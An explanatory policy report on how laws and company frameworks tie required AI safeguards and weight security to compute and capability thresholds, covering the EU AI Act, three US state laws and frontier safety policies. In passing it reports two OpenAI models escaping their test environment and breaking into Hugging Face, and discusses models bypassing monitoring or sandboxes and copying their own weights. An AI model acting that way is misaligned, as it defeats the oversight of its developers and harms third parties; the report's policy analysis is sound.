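# Mitigation requirements for AI systems above risk thresholds

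## What does it mean for a threshold to trigger required mitigations?

Under a mitigation requirement, the developer of an AI model must have certain protections in place once the model crosses a threshold, which is a stated level of training compute, capability or estimated risk. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk from the model, such as a lock on a server room or a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. The European Union and several American states now have laws of this kind, and the largest AI companies publish safety policies with the same structure. The rules apply to a small class of systems, often called "frontier AI", which are general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their day.

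Much of this subject concerns a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers, stored in files, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished model costs far less. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights therefore avoids the cost of creating the model. They can also train the copy a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer has no way to recall it. In an early example from February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

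### Compute, capability and risk

Training compute is the number of elementary arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, that a developer's chips carry out during training. For pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, engineers use a rough formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 300 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so this model would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one.

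Regulators like compute thresholds because they are easy to apply. Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold in 2023, noted that a compute threshold is simple and objective, and that developers can work out before training whether a model will cross it. Compute is also expensive, so a company that crosses the threshold can usually afford to comply. The main flaw they identified is that better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, so new models just below a fixed threshold are more likely to be dangerous each year. They tentatively proposed using a formula to lower the threshold as newer models score better on standard tests.

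Changes in how developers build models have since weakened the link further. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90 to 99 percent of training compute at the time the EU drafted its Act. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks). Regulatory counts often omit the compute used for these methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. An operator can increase it to get better results without changing the model's training total.

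In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a 10²⁶ threshold alone misses capable models and said the company has favoured 10²⁵ since June, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

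David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to that lower figure a few days earlier, saying that it would burden smaller developers and is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His concern about cost has some merit, because Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. His comparison with 10²⁷ looks much weaker after Anthropic's disclosure, even if Anthropic's largest models may use more than 10²⁶. Compute is still an easy first filter for deciding whose models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor measure of danger.

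A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for it, a tester can ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Such a test comes much closer to measuring the harm itself, but it requires a model that is at least partly trained, and the result depends on the tester's effort. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The same model could therefore fall below a threshold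 in a test that allows little compute but exceed it in one that allows more.

Estimated risk goes beyond capability to include how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs behind a monitored login and anyone can download the other. Anderljung and colleagues would measure a model's contribution against what a person could already do without it, and would take account of society's existing defences. Legislators ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Anderljung and colleagues expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". Rules therefore tend to combine the approaches, using compute to decide who must run tests and the test results to decide which protections the model needs.

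### From trigger to consequence

A complete rule has four parts. The trigger determines when the duty begins, and the required mitigation is what the developer must then have in place. A test of adequacy establishes whether the mitigation works well enough by judging the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the mitigation is operating. The fourth part is a consequence for failing the test. Anderljung and colleagues list several that a regulator could use, from publishing the developer's name to fines and the loss of a licence. Without a test, a developer could comply by installing a filter of any quality, and a failed test with no consequence only provides information.

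Suppose a rule requires cyber tests for every model over 10²⁵ operations. A hypothetical model, Heron, has 2.7 × 10²⁵, as in the example above, so it must be tested. Forty volunteers with basic programming skills try to break into a mock company network. Three of the twenty working without Heron succeed (15 percent), compared with fourteen of the twenty working with it (70 percent). The rule sets its capability threshold at a gain of 30 percentage points, and Heron has triggered it with a gain of 55.

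A gain of 25 points would have been harder to judge. In groups of twenty, one volunteer's luck could account for the missing five points, and users may later find ways to get more out of the model. A careful regulator would add a safety margin to allow for uncertainty about capabilities, tests and mitigations. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests setting a lower "buffer" threshold that prompts action before a model reaches the main one.

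The rule now requires two sets of mitigations, one against misuse and one for the security of the weights. Heron must refuse to help with intrusions, the developer must monitor accounts for signs of attack, and only vetted security professionals may use the model's full cyber abilities. The weights must be secure against an organised criminal group.

To test the mitigations, the developer uses red-teaming, in which specialists it has authorized attack the system to find weaknesses. One team tries to steal the weights and fails. Another has 200 hours to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. After 30 hours, the team finds a phrasing that gets Heron to help fully with intrusions again.

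Heron has failed, so the developer may not release it to the public. The developer can repair the safeguards and request a new test, perhaps serving only vetted customers in the meantime. If it releases Heron anyway, the regulator will fine it. If the thieves had won instead, delaying the launch would have achieved little, because criminals can steal an unreleased model. The developer would have had to change its internal work, for example by halting training or moving the weights to isolated machines. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer consider deleting a model if it cannot reduce the model's severe risks with enough confidence.

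The numbers in this story are difficult to set because no settled science determines them. Somebody had to choose 30 points and 200 hours, and had to decide to plan for attacks by criminals rather than by a foreign intelligence service. The UK government's guide acknowledges that predefined tests are unlikely to detect every identified risk reliably, and advises companies to weigh other evidence too, such as expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour.

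### Safeguards, security measures and cyber defence

Heron's mitigations were of two types, safeguards and security measures. Safeguards control what a model will do or who may use it, and include refusal training, filters, monitoring and vetted access. Security measures protect the model and its infrastructure from theft, tampering or unauthorised access, through means such as encryption or strict limits on which employees can access the weights.

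Security and safeguards are poor substitutes for each other. Even the best data centre security doesn't stop a paying customer from using a jailbreak. And safeguards, however good, last only while the developer controls the weights, because a thief can train the safeguards away or run the model without its filters. Safeguards on a model that the developer intends to keep closed therefore depend on security.

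"Cyber defence" needs some care, because people use the phrase for three different jobs:

- protecting the model from thieves, which is the work of security measures;
- stopping the model's users from attacking other people's computers, which is the work of safeguards;
- strengthening society's own systems, such as hospital networks, power grids and widely used software, against attacks from any source.

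Brundage and colleagues' scheme for auditing AI companies puts misuse for cyberattacks and theft of a model in separate categories of risk. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, as Heron's developer did.

People outside the AI company do most of the work of strengthening society's systems, yet that work affects how dangerous a model is. If hospitals repair their software faster, Heron poses less risk to them, even though its training compute and test scores stay the same. Models can help with those repairs. Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated discovery of software flaws might favour defenders, provided they find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them. Safeguards can hinder this work, because a model that refuses every question about breaking into computers is of little use to the people who secure them.

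Protection of the model itself is the main worked case in what follows, and "cyber defence" without further explanation means that.

### Origins in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) proposed that a model's assessed risk should determine the terms of its release. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The proposal responded to three difficulties: dangerous abilities can emerge without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and copies spread fast. A model with no severe risk would need no special restrictions. If the assessment left notable doubt, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period such as twelve months. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses would need state-of-the-art protections, such as identity checks on customers. The developer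 would not release a model whose severe risks it could not confidently reduce. The paper called for a public authority to enforce such standards and reserved licensing for the most dangerous activities. It also acknowledged that hasty rules could become fixed too early, strengthen incumbents or fall under the industry's influence.

The UK government published *Emerging Processes* that October, shortly before it hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The document described the idea as a procedure companies could adopt, called "responsible capability scaling". A developer would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, reassess the remaining risk once those were in place, and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold without them. Thresholds were to be concrete enough that observers with the same information would agree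 on whether a model had crossed one. Securing model weights and preventing misuse were separate entries in the document's list of nine processes. The list was not binding. The government presented it as a snapshot of emerging practice, and some companies were already following parts of it. Legislators have since put some of these steps into law, though the state does not always choose the mitigations. California lets developers design them and empowers public bodies to check the developers' claims, an approach that Singer and colleagues (2026) examine in *Trust but Verify*.

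## What mitigations does the law already require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose and to protect the models from theft. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, require large developers to publish a plan for doing so and to follow it. A developer can therefore break European law by having weak mitigations, but it breaks the state laws by having no plan or not following it. Under all four laws, the developer chooses most of the protections.

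| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk | Direct duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | As in California | As in California |
| Securing weights | Direct duty to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity | Framework describes how the developer secures unreleased weights | As in California | Framework on California's model |
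| Outside checks | Commission may test the model; voluntary Code calls for outside evaluators | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

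### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that has a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class, but its developer may contest this.

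The first paragraph of *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the developer four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and track and report serious incidents. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

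Two of these duties, on systemic risk and cybersecurity, directly require mitigations, but neither names a specific protection. A developer could not tell from Article 55 alone whether its model needs an output filter, or whether its data centre must withstand only a lone criminal or also a foreign intelligence service. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague on implementation and considers it unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice.

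The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's request, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of systemic-risk models. The Code's terms for safeguards and security measures are "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations".

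The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that signs the Code can show that it meets the Act by following it, which takes less paperwork than other routes. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

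Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. CSET describes the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55(2) gives that presumption to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write for use with EU law. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still breached the Act, though its endorsement of the Code would make such a case awkward to bring.

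The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it must show compliance another way for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU.

Many signatories are too small for the Safety and Security chapter to matter to them. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or consider criteria other than compute. The Code's demands make more sense for this small group, since a frontier company can afford a security team and months of testing that a smaller one cannot.

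### Safeguards and the decision to release

Each signatory writes a framework that divides every major risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and outlines the mitigations the model would need at each tier. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then assesses its model against the framework, at least before putting the model on the market.

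Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, it must act before proceeding:

1. It limits the model's availability as necessary, by keeping it off the market, restricting its licence or uses, withdrawing it or recalling it.
2. It adds safeguards, security measures or both.
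3. It repeats the assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable.

After the successful jailbreak, Heron's developer would have to repeat this process only if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires it to justify them and include a safety margin, but a lenient company could still release a model that a strict one would hold back.

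Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (further training that strips out refusals) as examples. The developer must also take account of how it releases the model, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, while attackers of a hosted model mostly have to rely on jailbreaks.

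The measure gives eight examples of safeguards:

- filtering and cleaning the training data;
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs;
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests;
- staging access, for instance by serving only vetted users at first or holding back the weights;
- offering tools that other people can use to reduce the model's risks;
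- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour with high assurance;
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as model identifiers and incident monitoring;
- other emerging methods, such as making a model's written reasoning transparent or preventing it from subverting its other safeguards.

No single item on the list is compulsory, so a signatory could leave out any of the eight if its other defences were robust enough. The first four are familiar practice at large AI companies, while quantitative guarantees are still largely a research goal for models of this size.

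The Code sets no numerical threshold for an adequate safeguard. It does not specify how many hours a safeguard should withstand attack, how skilled the attackers should be or what share of attacks may succeed. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, and "state of the art" as work that goes beyond best practice. An introductory clause adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The standard should therefore rise as the industry's methods improve, but regulators will struggle to enforce it where the whole industry is weak, such as in stopping determined jailbreakers.

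### The choice of attacker

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security measures should stop. The signatory chooses these attackers, but must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will be able to do later.

The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but start without access to the company. The insiders range from senior managers and disgruntled employees to planted industrial spies. The Code also counts an AI model as an insider if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the company's systems.

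A major intelligence service could easily outspend that outside group, but the Code does not expressly require companies to defend against one. They must do so only if states are among the "other expected threat actors". A company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that no state wants a copy, but under the Code the company makes that judgement itself and has to defend it only afterwards.

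Measure 6.2 then requires security measures that meet the goal, including those in an appendix, such as encryption and control over who can access the weights. The appendix pairs each measure with an objective. For example, it lists encryption with at least 256-bit security as a way to prevent unauthorised access to stored weights. If a listed measure does not suit a company's systems, the company may use an alternative that achieves the same objective. It may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

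This makes the Code much more specific about security than about safeguards. A reviewer can check whether a company encrypts its weights to the stated strength and reviews access permissions at least every six months, as the Code requires. Deciding whether a refusal is "sufficiently robust" takes far more judgement. The drafters could draw on decades of established practice in computer security, but safeguards for language models are much newer.

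The security duties last until the developer securely deletes the weights or publishes them for download. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption covers more models whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, so a company may become free to relax its protection of an older model.

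### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must explain its choices in a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must give a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if Heron's safety depended on a filter that no known jailbreak could defeat, one such condition would be that someone finds a jailbreak that defeats it.

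The report describes every safeguard, how it meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations. For security, it states which attackers the company is defending against, what measures the company uses, and why any substitute for a listed measure achieves the same objective. It also compares the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. The AI Office could infer from a large difference that the company's case depends heavily on its mitigations working.

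To help officials check the company's account, the report includes all test results relevant to the systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. The company must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

The AI Office does not have to approve any of this before launch. The company must provide the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. If it plans a change that would undermine the original justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The AI Office normally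 receives the unredacted report, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### European enforcement since August 2026

Developers had a year to adjust before the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For models already on the market when the duties began in 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

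Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission turn the general duty to mitigate into a specific order. If the Commission's evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can request that the developer implement mitigations. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers mitigations during it, the Commission can make them binding. European law could therefore require a particular filter or access control for one model but not for others.

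The Commission has so far mainly gathered information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

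An incident in July had already put pressure on the Commission. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

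According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions directly concern mitigations, but requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's powers. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

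The letter also argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A shortage of staff makes this difficult. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit, and that a study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office may therefore have to rely heavily on Model Reports and give only a few models a close technical examination.

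The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. The rules on "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on how people use a system, will apply from December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare points out that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### California

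California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches each task listed in the statute, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations in response to its assessments, and reviewing whether those mitigations are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and which cybersecurity practices protect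 unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

The statute does not specify what any of these practices must contain, and it has no equivalent of the Code's ten professional attackers or 256-bit encryption. A company with modest filters and ordinary corporate security could probably satisfy this part of the law if it described them truthfully and kept them running. In its findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It did not impose a general duty to mitigate those risks.

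SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harm than the AI Act. Its frameworks cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents in which a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Qualifying scenarios include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 has no separate category for manipulation of public opinion, which the Code treats as a compulsory risk.

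Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. It requires transparency reports for new models and reports of critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

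SB 53 allows a company to weaken the commitments in its framework, however, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Having to publish an embarrassing justification may deter some companies, but the provision gives the state no power to reject the change.

SB 53's compute threshold leaves another gap because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it and so do not count as frontier models under the law.

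### New York

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature initially passed in June 2025 was a stronger kind of law. It would have required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards before deploying a frontier model, and prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like Article 55, it would have made poor mitigation a violation in itself.

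Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Lawmakers removed the direct order and the prohibition rather than specify the safeguards, and adopted California's approach. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

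From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks governing their models, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Other frontier developers have lighter duties. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company cannot avoid it just by having its offices elsewhere.

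New York's law differs from California's in giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The department could use that authority to require more detail about mitigations, but it is unclear whether a law built around disclosure would let it prescribe particular safeguards. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

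The amendments also reduced the penalties. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final ceilings are $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 percent of the total. A single fine of that size would barely affect a decision to launch, though several violations, a lawsuit or bad publicity might affect it more.

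### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, it requires large developers to publish their plans for mitigating potentially catastrophic risks. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of Illinois's audit requirement.

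Under that requirement, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can examine records and systems that outsiders never see. This addresses a weakness in California's approach, where the Attorney General may have little way of knowing whether a company follows its framework unless an employee comes forward or something goes wrong.

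A compliance audit makes a developer more likely to keep its promises, but doesn't necessarily lead it to promise more. If a company's framework promises to encrypt the weights and test every model for jailbreaks, the auditor can check that the company did both. The company could still pass if the tests were too easy or the encryption keys were poorly chosen for the threat, unless its framework or the Act set a standard for those things.

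The Illinois framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a year after the duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all of them. A company that has to pay for an Illinois audit may well follow its framework everywhere.

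### The same launch under both approaches

Suppose Heron's developer, now a large company, trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to fall under both the European and Californian laws. The company's red team again finds a jailbreak after 30 hours. Its managers decide that few criminals would persist that long, and they want to launch.

In Europe, the company would have to justify its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it has signed the Code, it must explain in its Model Report why a safeguard that failed after 30 hours is "sufficiently robust". The AI Office might accept the argument, perhaps because monitoring would catch an attacker well before then. If not, the Commission could evaluate the model itself and request better safeguards if it found a serious concern. The company might have launched the model by then, but it could not defend itself just by showing that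 it had followed its own plan.

In California, what the law requires depends much more on what the company has published. If a company promises in its framework not to launch a model until its safeguards have survived 200 hours of attack, launching it sooner is a violation. The same launch is probably lawful if the company promised only to test safeguards and consider the results. Weaker promises therefore carry less legal risk, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

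European law may reduce that incentive. A company that sells in both markets must already work out detailed tiers and mitigations for the AI Office, and would save effort by publishing much the same framework in California. California's Attorney General could then enforce the commitments it had made in Europe. But the Code does not require this, and a cautious legal department could give the AI Office the full version and publish a less detailed one in California.

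## How do developers match mitigations to levels of capability?

Because these laws leave most of the detail about mitigations to developers, much of it appears in the companies' own frontier frameworks. These list capability thresholds and state what protections a model needs at each one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found the same main parts across much of the industry: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting work.

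The clearest example is the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber, and each threshold requires a numbered deployment level, which governs safeguards, and a numbered security level, which governs protection of the weights. Separate levels make it easy to see which kind of protection has failed. For example, Heron, whose defences stopped the thieves but not the jailbreakers, might meet its security level but not its deployment level.

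### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table gives the first biological and cyber thresholds in each version.

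| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyber threshold | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm |
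| Safeguards | "High" standard against misuse; for cyber, also against the model's own misbehaviour | Classifiers, vetted access, red-teaming and bug bounties | A safety case for the release |
| Security | "High" standard | "ASL-3" controls | Roughly SL2 on RAND's scale |
| When due | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release; misbehaviour safeguards before large-scale internal use | Continuous, with no stage named | Safety case before general release |

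OpenAI's and Anthropic's first biological thresholds concern much the same person, someone with a basic technical background who could not make a biological weapon alone. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as chatbots improve. If OpenAI compared each new model with the rival chatbots of its time, each might add only a little help, and none would cross the threshold even as the danger grew.

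At this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, separate models that scan conversations and block dangerous material, with exemptions for trusted users. ASL-3 also covers security. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access to the model weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

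Google DeepMind relies more on argument. Before general release, the company must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in that setting. This lets engineers choose whatever safeguards suit the model, but an outsider cannot predict which ones from the framework alone.

The second biological threshold concerns new weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on this one. OpenAI's threshold applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or that could complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate protections. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic would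 extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and share its analysis of the threats with policymakers.

Alongside that plan, Anthropic recommends stricter security for the whole industry than the plan commits the company to. At this second threshold, it thinks a developer would probably need roughly SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. ASL-3 security does not cover sophisticated insiders or state-controlled insiders.

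### Cyber thresholds and timing

OpenAI's first cyber threshold, High, depends on what a model can automate, while its first biological threshold depends on how much the model helps a novice. Heron's large boost to amateur hackers would worry OpenAI's testers, but before deciding whether the model reaches High, they would also want to know whether it could run an attack from beginning to end against a reasonably well-defended target.

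OpenAI says that a model at its cyber threshold might bypass the monitoring and sandboxes (isolated test environments) that constrain it if the model could also act alone for long periods. The cyber threshold therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, while the first biological threshold does not.

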